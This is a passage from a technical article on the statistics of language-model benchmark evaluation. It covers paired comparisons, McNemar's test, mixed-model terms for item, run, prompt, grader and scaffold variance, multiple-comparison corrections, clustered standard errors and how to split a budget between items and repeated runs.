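where ρ_S, ρ_C and ρ_B are the shares of the total variance due to shared difficulty, model-specific difficulty and runs. Without a run effect, the two errors in the naive formula balance at J = 1 + 0.11/0.04, or 3.75 runs. An evaluator who moves from three runs to four therefore goes from slightly too much caution to slightly too little, and every further run makes the naive formula worse.

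The split of 0.11 and 0.04 is invented but realistic. For single runs, it gives a paired standard error of 3.61 points, close to the standard error of 3.46 points for one model's score. Wang found that these two standard errors are nearly equal on many benchmarks.

### Calculate it from the differences

To get the paired standard error, the analyst averages each item over its runs for each model and subtracts one average from the other. The standard deviation of the I differences, divided by √I, is the standard error for the item population if there is no run effect. This is averaging by item, applied to gaps instead of scores, so it too misses run effects. To allow for them, add a correction from each model's own grid:

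estimated Var(difference) = s²_D/I + [(MS_B − MS_E) for one model + (MS_B − MS_E) for the other]/(IJ),

where s²_D is the variance of the item differences. In the example, the spread of the differences alone gives 2.21 points and the correction raises this to 2.39.

With one run per model, the difference on each item is 1, 0 or −1, and only the items on which the models disagree help show which is better. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses just those items. It compares b, the number of items only the first model passes, with c, the number only the second passes. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so the test compares the gap between b and c with what fair coin tosses would produce. Under that hypothesis, the standard error of the difference is √(b+c)/I. With the example's variances and no run effect, two equally good models would disagree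 on about 52 of the 200 items, which gives a standard error of 3.61 points. If their results were independent, they would disagree on 96, which gives the naive standard error of 4.90 points.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a close case from HellaSwag, a 10,042-item test of common sense, in which Llama-3-8B and gemma-7B scored 0.46 percentage points apart. The approximate version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gives 0.054. These figures imply that one model was right and the other wrong on only about 550 items, split roughly 298 to 252. Whether the difference is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the version of the test, which is a poor basis for choosing a model.

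Across 40 such comparisons, the paired test typically needed less than half as many items as an unpaired one to detect the same gap. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is a paired one.)

McNemar's test doesn't extend to pooled runs. If the analyst matches run 1 of one model with run 1 of the other, and so on, the example has 2,000 pairs of outcomes. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.14 points, less than half the correct one.

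### A mixed model with too few terms

Mixed-model software can also do the pairing, but only if the analyst includes the right effects. A model with a fixed effect for each AI model and random effects for items and runs omits c_mi, so it assumes that the expected gap between two AI models is the same on every item.

Such a model, fitted to the example with ten runs, would give a standard error of about 1.30 points, even less than the naive 1.55. The item effects absorb the shared difficulty, which cancels in the comparison. The residual absorbs the model-specific shifts, so the software treats each of the ten answers to an item as independent evidence about them. The 1.30 points is the standard error for a fixed benchmark, so it applies only to these 200 items, although the analyst believes the random item effects make it general. If the analyst also leaves out the run effects, the standard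 error falls to 1.05 points, and a test based on it would give a false positive nearly 40% of the time.

In the notation of lme4, the missing piece is the third term of

score ~ model + (1|item) + (1|item:model) + (1|run),

where each run has a label of its own. For passes and fails, the same terms go into glmer, but its approximation is again unreliable with few runs per item, and the coefficient for the AI model needs converting from log-odds to a gap in pass rates. For a complete grid, the item differences avoid both problems.

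*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that leaving the item term out of a mixed model can increase the standard error of the accuracy gap between two language models. Six small open models answered 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects, with accuracies from 23.8% to 29.1%. A linear mixed model with a random effect for subject but none for question gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the gap between two models. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a typical paired test.

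The standard error of the difference between two models fell because the question effects accounted for part of the residual variance. Without them, the residual variance was 0.1834, which gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.1834/1,497), or 1.57 points. Including them reduced the residual variance by 0.057 to 0.1265, which gives 1.30 points. A subject effect can't do this, because each answer has to be compared with the other models' answers to the same question, and two questions on the same subject may differ greatly in difficulty.

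This mixed model has no model-by-item term and doesn't need one, because each model answers each question only once. The model-specific shifts are in the residual, whose variance is correctly divided by the number of questions. If an evaluator collected ten answers per question to make the result more reliable and fitted the same mixed model, the standard error would be too small.

In Mandujano Reyes's separate paired tests, the standard errors range from 1.13 points, for the base and chat versions of Yi-6B, to 1.40 points, for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1. The same questions tend to be hard for related models, so a gap between them is easier to detect. The mixed model doesn't show this variation because it pools all the pairs and gives each one the same standard error of 1.30 points.

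### The dispute over maximal models

Psycholinguists have argued for more than a decade about random slopes, which let the effect of an experimental condition vary across participants or items. When the conditions are AI models, an item's random slope is a model-by-item effect.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, argue that a test of a planned hypothesis should include every random effect that the design justifies, which they call the maximal model. They consider a random slope necessary when each combination of item and condition has more than one observation. A benchmark analysis therefore needs the model-by-item term when each model answers each item at least twice.

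The simulated experiments had 24 participants and 12 or 24 items, and every item appeared in both conditions. When the condition had no effect on average, models without random slopes found a significant effect 44% to 50% of the time at a nominal 5% level, and the rate was higher with 24 items than with 12. Maximal models gave false positives about 6% of the time in the same test.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, including Baayen and Bates, replied in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015). They agree that leaving out a large random slope is dangerous, but show that including an unnecessary one makes real effects harder to detect. In their simulation of 50 participants and 20 items with no random slopes, the maximal model detected a real effect 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the model without slopes. The maximal model's false positive rate was 3%, below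 the rate the analyst had set. They recommend starting with the maximal model and removing terms that the data don't support, using a lenient test so that doubtful terms stay in.

The two groups simulated different amounts of slope variance. Barr and colleagues drew it from the same range as the other variances, so it was usually substantial. Matuschek and colleagues focused mainly on slope variances so small that an experiment of ordinary size could barely detect them. They say that the situation could be different in much larger experiments.

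On most benchmarks, both recommendations lead to the same statistical model. In the example with 200 items and ten runs, the expected mean square is 0.49 for the model-by-item term and 0.09 for the residual, so no sensible selection procedure would remove the term. If the true model-by-item variance were zero, keeping the term would barely widen the 95% interval, because 200 items provide 199 degrees of freedom and the multiplier rises only from 1.96 to 1.97. An evaluator with repeated runs should therefore always include the term when the claim is about the item population.

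The dispute matters more for run effects. With three training seeds for each of two models, a comparison limited by seed noise has four degrees of freedom and a 95% interval multiplier of 2.78, so including the effect widens the interval considerably. But a test for the effect with so few seeds would often miss a real one, and Barr and colleagues warn that selection will drop terms only because the data are too scarce to detect them. The decision to include a run effect should be based on the design, so training seeds need one regardless of the test result.

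### Comparing methods over many training runs

Many evaluations compare ways of training a model rather than two finished models. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, were early to use mixed models for this. They re-examined BART+R3F, a fine-tuning method that had held the record for summarizing news articles, and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of the same language model. They scored each summary with Rouge, which measures how many words or phrases it shares with a reference summary. Their statistical model has a fixed effect for the method and a random effect for each article, which pairs the two methods' scores on the same article.

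The best copy trained with the new method scored 44.72, and the best baseline copy scored 44.15. Hagmann and colleagues then included all 30 copies trained with the settings the method's inventors had listed, which combined three strengths of a regularization penalty, two types of noise and five training seeds. The new method's average fell to 41.06, and the baseline scored higher. Both results had p-values below 0.0001.

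The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests compare different things. The test of the best copies compares two particular copies, and there is no reason to doubt it. The reversal is a claim about the method across its settings, and the p-value is too small for that claim. The test, as Hagmann and colleagues write it, has no random effect for the setting or the trained copy, so it counts every summary as separate evidence about the method. In their variance analysis, the standard deviation between penalty strengths is about 5 points. If the three strengths were a random sample, their average would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, and the gap to the baseline is only 3.1. But the inventors chose the three values, so it makes more sense to report each one separately. Hagmann and colleagues did find that the strongest penalty had the lowest scores on one version of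 Rouge.

They call the effect of the training seed negligible, at 0.7% of the variance. That share corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about twice the best new copy's 0.57-point lead over the best baseline.

Agents raise a similar problem, because a model's score depends on the scaffold that runs it. Hardy and colleagues analyzed nearly 30,000 attempts by 54 models on nine agent benchmarks, using logistic mixed models with effects for models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations. They measured reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was 0.94 or higher on every benchmark for fixed pairs of a model and a scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models.

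The difference comes from scaffolds that suit some models better than others. Only adding scaffolds reduces this variance, so adding tasks can't remove it. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an infinite number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Most of these benchmarks used only two scaffolds, so the exact values are very uncertain. Even so, a customer choosing a complete agent can rely on such a ranking, while a researcher who attributes the results to the model alone should test it with several scaffolds.

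### More than two models

A leaderboard with six models allows 15 pairwise comparisons, and if each has a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive becomes likely. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, and at least one of their six pairwise comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations. The rate would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but false positives tend to occur together in comparisons that share a model.

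The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of 15 tests must reach p < 0.0033. It brought the error rate in that simulation down to 4%. Holm's method guarantees the same limit on the error rate and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

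Among the six models on MMLU-Pro, five of the 15 paired comparisons were significant before correction, and three remained significant after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. With the mixed model's standard errors, only two remained significant after Bonferroni, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold. Mandujano Reyes presents this as a sign of how fragile a borderline ranking can be. But Holm's threshold for the third-smallest p-value is 0.05/13, or 0.0038, so Holm's method would have kept all three. Much of the apparent fragility comes from using Bonferroni, the more conservative correction.

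Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small gaps harder to establish. With a Bonferroni correction for 15 comparisons, a benchmark needs about 80% more items to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. An evaluator can reduce the number of extra items needed by naming the important comparisons in advance. A developer who only wants to know whether a new model beats its predecessor is making one comparison, so no correction is needed.

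A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every pair tested, not only the pairs reported. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, highlights the eight gaps between adjacent models in a ranking of nine but corrects for all 36 pairs.

Some recent benchmarks report paired comparisons corrected for multiple testing. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares nine models on about 160 tasks and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results and is less strict than Holm's method. Of the 36 differences between models, 34 remained significant, and the other two were between models ranked next to each other. *CADEngBench* (2026), an engineering design benchmark, uses exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction for 28 pairs of models. No difference on its hardest level remained significant, which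 the paper interprets as insufficient evidence of a difference, not as evidence that the models are equally good.

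## Allow for prompts, graders and related items, and choose the number of runs

Most evaluations use one prompt wording and one grading method. If the wording is confusing or the grader is lenient, every outcome shifts in the same direction, and the spread between items and runs doesn't reflect that shift. Some items are also related, such as questions about the same reading passage. A model with only item and run effects leaves out all of these influences, so its standard error can still be too small.

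### A term for each shared factor

The remedy is to add a variance for each factor that outcomes share. Suppose an evaluator uses I items, J runs, P prompt wordings and G graders in every combination, with N separate answers in total. Then

Var(pass rate) = σ²_A/I + σ²_B/J + σ²_P/P + σ²_G/G + σ²_AP/(IP) + σ²_AG/(IG) + σ²_PG/(PG) + σ²_E/N.

The grader variance σ²_G measures how much graders differ in overall leniency, and the item-by-grader variance σ²_AG measures how much they disagree about particular items. The terms for prompt wordings work the same way. A second grader who marks the same answers doesn't increase N, because the chance variation in those answers affects both graders' scores.

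Adding items shrinks only the terms with I or N in the denominator. The terms for runs, wordings, graders and wording-grader combinations stay the same however long the benchmark is.

In the example with 200 items, ten runs and no run effect, the standard error was 2.82 percentage points. If scores vary across prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points and the evaluator used only one wording, the correct standard error is 3.46 points. Ignoring this variation matters far more with 5,000 items, where the correct standard error is 2.08 points instead of 0.56. Averaging over five wordings would reduce the 2.08 to 1.06.

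As with items, which terms to include depends on the claim. If a benchmark's rules prescribe one prompt and one grader, and the claim covers only scores under those rules, the analyst can drop the prompt and grader terms.

### Prompt and grader variance in practice

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these terms on real data. In the safety study, three language models graded 141 items as safe or unsafe. Each grader judged every item eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 judgments. Because only the grading was repeated, the repetitions measure noise in the graders and not in the model under test.

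Item-by-grader variance made up 43.9% of the total, residual variance 28% and item variance 18%. The overall safe rate was 94.2%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Messing projected that using a single grader would more than double the variance of that rate, doubling the items would reduce it by 39%, and adding five replications would reduce it by less than 0.1%.

Better graders may not agree with each other more than weaker ones do. When Messing regraded 24 of the safety items with three sets of three models, the item-by-grader share was 61% for the leading commercial models, 28% for open models and 24% for the original mixed set. These shares are rough because there were so few items and graders, but they don't support relying on a single strong grader.

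The shares also depend on the scale. In a logistic mixed model, the item-by-grader share rises from 44% to 87%, because small differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 are large differences in log-odds. The residual variance on that scale is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.3, which is only 1.8% of the total. The item-by-grader standard deviation is therefore about 12.6 log-odds, so each grader is almost perfectly consistent on most items, but the graders disagree with one another. The formula above requires variances on the pass-rate scale.

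### Why small shared shifts matter most

Messing also compared standard errors that include every factor with naive ones, calculated by averaging by item. These naive errors are larger than the binomial error for repeated answers, but in the April 2026 version they were still 43% too small in the safety study and 57% too small on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In the November revision, they were 53% to 70% too small in the safety study and a study of political ideology.

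The MMLU study used 200 questions, five prompt wordings, three temperatures, three tested models and eight replications. Differences between wordings accounted for 0.5% of the variance of a single outcome, and differences in how wordings affected each model accounted for another 1.5%. Averaging over 200 questions divides the other variances by at least 200 but does not reduce these two. Together they therefore make up 83% of the variance of a score from one model and one wording, up from 2% for a single outcome. The standard error of that score is about 5.9 points. The naive figure of 2.4 is 59% too small, close to Messing's 57%.

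One defective prompt may explain much of this. The November revision drops one of the five wordings because that wording didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Despite the large gap in standard errors, the naive 95% intervals contained the average score in 42 of the 45 combinations of wording, model and temperature (93%). Three misses are what we would see if one wording failed with one model at all three temperatures.

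In the safety study, the naive intervals contained the overall average only 80% of the time. Messing attributes this to the item-by-grader variance, but the spread of one grader's item scores already includes that variance. The naive standard error leaves out shifts in the scores of all items that come from the choice of grader or wording. With 141 items, shared shifts amounting to about 1% of the variance of a single judgment would make the naive standard error 43% too small.

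Adding items makes the problem worse. In Messing's simulation, coverage of the naive interval fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. At 2,000 items the interval extends only 0.015 on either side of the estimate, while the shifts from using one wording, one temperature and one grader have a combined standard deviation of about 0.23. Messing enlarged some of these shifts to make the effect visible, so coverage would fall less steeply on an ordinary benchmark.

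A second test resampled real gradings of 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The naive interval from one grader and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% coverage with 2,000. Intervals that included the variances for wordings and graders kept coverage at or above 95%.

Comparing two models under the same grader removes the effect of the grader's general leniency, which raises both scores equally, but not the effect of a grader's preference for one of the models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only adding graders, not items, can reduce this model-by-grader variance.

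Scaffolds have a similar effect on agent benchmarks, even when automated tests do the grading. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six scaffolds, and estimated a model-by-scaffold standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals, which account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard. After Messing included the scaffold variance, they separated none. If two models are run under a single scaffold, this variance alone gives the gap between them a standard error of 4.9 points. To claim that one model is better in general, and not just under that scaffold, an evaluator would need a gap of nearly 10 points, even with unlimited tasks.

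### Items that come in families

Several questions about one passage, or translations of one question, form a family of related items. If the benchmark has F families, the variance of the pass rate has an extra term, σ²_F/F, which adding more questions about the same passages can't shrink.

Miller gives a formula that needs no estimate of σ²_F. Write s_i for the score of item i, averaged over its runs, s̄ for the overall score, n for the number of items and SE for the standard error from averaging by item. The clustered standard error is

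SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × [sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same family. If related items tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

In the small grid of five items, suppose A and B belong to one passage, C and D to another, and E to a third. A and B are both 0.40 above the overall rate, so their two ordered pairs add 2 × 0.16 = 0.32. C is 0.15 above and D is 0.35 below, so their two pairs subtract 2 × 0.0525 = 0.105. The net addition of 0.215 raises the standard error from 0.18 to 0.20, before any correction for small samples.

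The table shows Miller's results for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H contain questions about reading passages, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in ten languages. The last column gives the correlation within a family that would produce each ratio if all families were the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied correlation |
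|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) likewise reports that clustered standard errors on popular benchmarks can be over three times the naive ones. The RACE-H result shows that the correction can be small. The correction depends on how large the families are and how alike their items are, so the analyst has to calculate it.

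Clustering by family also accounts for repeated runs, since all the answers to one item belong to the same family. It doesn't account for a shared prompt or grader, because those affect every family at once.

### Generalizability theory

Researchers in educational testing have long planned their measurements using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. A generalizability study (G-study) first estimates the variance of each factor from a crossed experiment. A decision study (D-study) then uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs.

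*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the method with simulated data. Three language models grade 120 short texts by learners of English, with four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree closely, with a reliability of about 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating is only 0.74 when other models and wordings count as equally acceptable. The D-study then predicts the effect of further calls.

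| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per text | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Extra runs help least because they reduce only run-to-run noise, which accounts for 6.7% of the variance, compared with 9.5% for disagreement between the models about particular texts.

Kishore wants to tell good texts from weak ones, so differences between texts are the signal, whereas in a pass rate, differences between items are noise and overall leniency matters much more. With Kishore's variances, differences in leniency make up less than 9% of the variance of one rating, but they would make up about 92% of the variance of the average rating across all 120 texts under a single wording and model.

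If the three models are the only graders of interest, Kishore treats them as fixed, which raises the reliability of the 4 × 3 × 1 design from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure applies only to verdicts from those three models. Averaging over graders also can't remove a fault they all share. Kishore built a preference for long texts into all three simulated models, and neither the reliability nor the usual measures of agreement with human graders revealed it.

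### New items or more runs

For a claim about the item population, adding new items is better than repeating old ones if both cost the same. With the variances of the 200-item example and no run effect, running 2,000 different items once each gives a standard error of 1.10 points, while running 200 items ten times each gives 2.82 points.

But a new item usually costs more than another call, because someone has to write it and check the answer. If an item costs c_I to make and a call costs c_R, then I items with J runs cost I(c_I + J·c_R). Multiplying this cost by the variance, (σ²_A + σ²_E/J)/I, cancels I and leaves

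σ²_A·c_I + σ²_E·c_R + J·σ²_A·c_R + σ²_E·c_I/J.

The budget is fixed, so the design with the smallest product has the smallest variance. Only the last two terms depend on J, and since one rises with J and the other falls, their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the best number of runs per item:

J = √((σ²_E/σ²_A) × (c_I/c_R)).

In the example, σ²_E/σ²_A is 0.09/0.15, or 0.6. If an item costs as much as 100 calls, the best number of runs is √60, or about 8. If an item costs as much as one call, the formula gives 0.8, so the evaluator should run each item once.

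Zhou and colleagues derived the same formula and found a ratio σ²_E/σ²_A of 0.28 on their 99 programming problems. They say that repeating becomes worthwhile once a problem costs as much as about 3.5 calls, which is where the formula reaches 1. But the number of runs must be whole, and going from J runs to J + 1 is worthwhile only if (σ²_E/σ²_A)(c_I/c_R) exceeds J(J + 1). A second run on their problems is therefore worthwhile only if a problem costs more than about 7 calls.

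The exact number of runs matters little. Five runs would be best on the benchmark if adding a problem cost as much as 88 model calls. If problems cost ten times that, using five runs would make the interval 1.3% wider than it would be under the best design. If they cost a tenth as much, it would be 9% wider.

They also calculated that infinitely many runs of the same items would reduce the variance by a factor of 1 + σ²_E/σ²_A compared with one run. The median factor across their models was 1.34, which narrows the interval by at most 14%, and the largest was 1.71, which narrows it by 23%. These figures come from a temperature of 0.3, and the gains could be larger at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty. In Miller's example with pass probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeats can remove up to two-thirds of the variance, and a second answer to each question removes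 half of that.

Some evaluations don't need repeated runs to remove the noise in answers. If a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, Miller recommends scoring the item by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. One call then gives the same precision as averaging infinitely many sampled answers.

For a claim about a fixed benchmark, only repeated runs reduce the standard error. If there is no run effect, 18 runs would bring it down to 0.5 points for the 200 items. For a claim about a training method, only training more copies of the model reduces the run variance. If the standard deviation between training seeds is 4 points, it takes 16 copies to reduce the seeds' contribution to the standard error to 1 point.

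### Unequal numbers of repeats

The budget formula gives every item the same number of runs, which wastes calls when most items always pass or always fail. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling items with uncertain results and stops sampling the others. In an evaluation planned for 200 items and ten runs, the program removed 57% to 97% of the trials across nine test settings and led to equivalent conclusions.

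*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between different tasks and repeats of some tasks. It uses disagreement between repeats to bound the error, so the interval narrows when the repeats agree. With 1,100 answers in every case on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%.

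When some items have more runs than others, the analyst should average within each item before averaging over items. Pooling all the answers would give the most weight to the items with uncertain results, because those items have the most runs.

### A pilot before the full evaluation

One run can't separate item variance from residual variance, and one wording can't reveal prompt variance, so planning needs a small pilot. A workable procedure is:

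1. State the claim, and list the factors it should generalize over: items, wordings, graders, scaffolds or training seeds.
2. Run a crossed pilot with at least two levels of each of these factors and at least two answers per item. Messing suggests 30 items, three wordings and five replications, or 450 calls with one grader.
3. Estimate the variances from mean squares or a linear mixed model, and replace negative estimates with zero.
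4. Put them into the variance formula for several affordable designs. If the largest term has no I or N in its denominator, add wordings, graders or trained copies before items.
5. Choose the number of runs per item with the budget formula.
6. Run the full evaluation and recalculate the standard error from its results. For any factor with only one level in the full evaluation, use the variance from the pilot.

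Suppose a pilot finds the same variances as in the example and a standard deviation of 2 points between prompt wordings. An item costs $20, a call costs $0.20 and the budget is $10,000. The formula then gives about eight runs. The table shows standard errors in percentage points, assuming each wording affects all items equally.

| Design | Items | SE without prompt variance | SE with prompt variance |
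|---|---|---|---|
| One run, one wording | 495 | 2.20 | 2.97 |
| Eight runs, one wording | 462 | 1.87 | 2.74 |
| Eight runs, a new wording for each | 462 | 1.87 | 2.00 |

The last design needs no more calls than the second. Giving each run its own wording turns prompt variance into a run effect, so the runs are crossed with the items. The mean-square formula for a complete grid then includes the prompt variance automatically. Because each run now also averages out some prompt variance, the optimal number of runs rises to 14, but using 14 would reduce the standard error only from 2.00 to 1.96.

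A pilot gives rough guidance. Messing used a $16 subset of a $75 experiment on political ideology to predict the variance of the full design. The prediction was within 6% for one scoring method and 26% too low for the other. The test was easier because the subset came from the same data. The pilot should use a model similar to the one in the full evaluation. In Messing's simulations, variances from one type of model predicted the error for another type with relative errors of 55% to 154%. The pilot still identified the most useful change to the design about nine times in ten.

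The variance between wordings or graders is the hardest to estimate. Messing found that estimates from three wordings have a small average error, but a single estimate can still be far off. With three models, Kishore estimated the variance between models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which are easy to write. Good graders are harder to find, so an evaluator with only two or three graders should usually treat them as fixed and name them in the claim.
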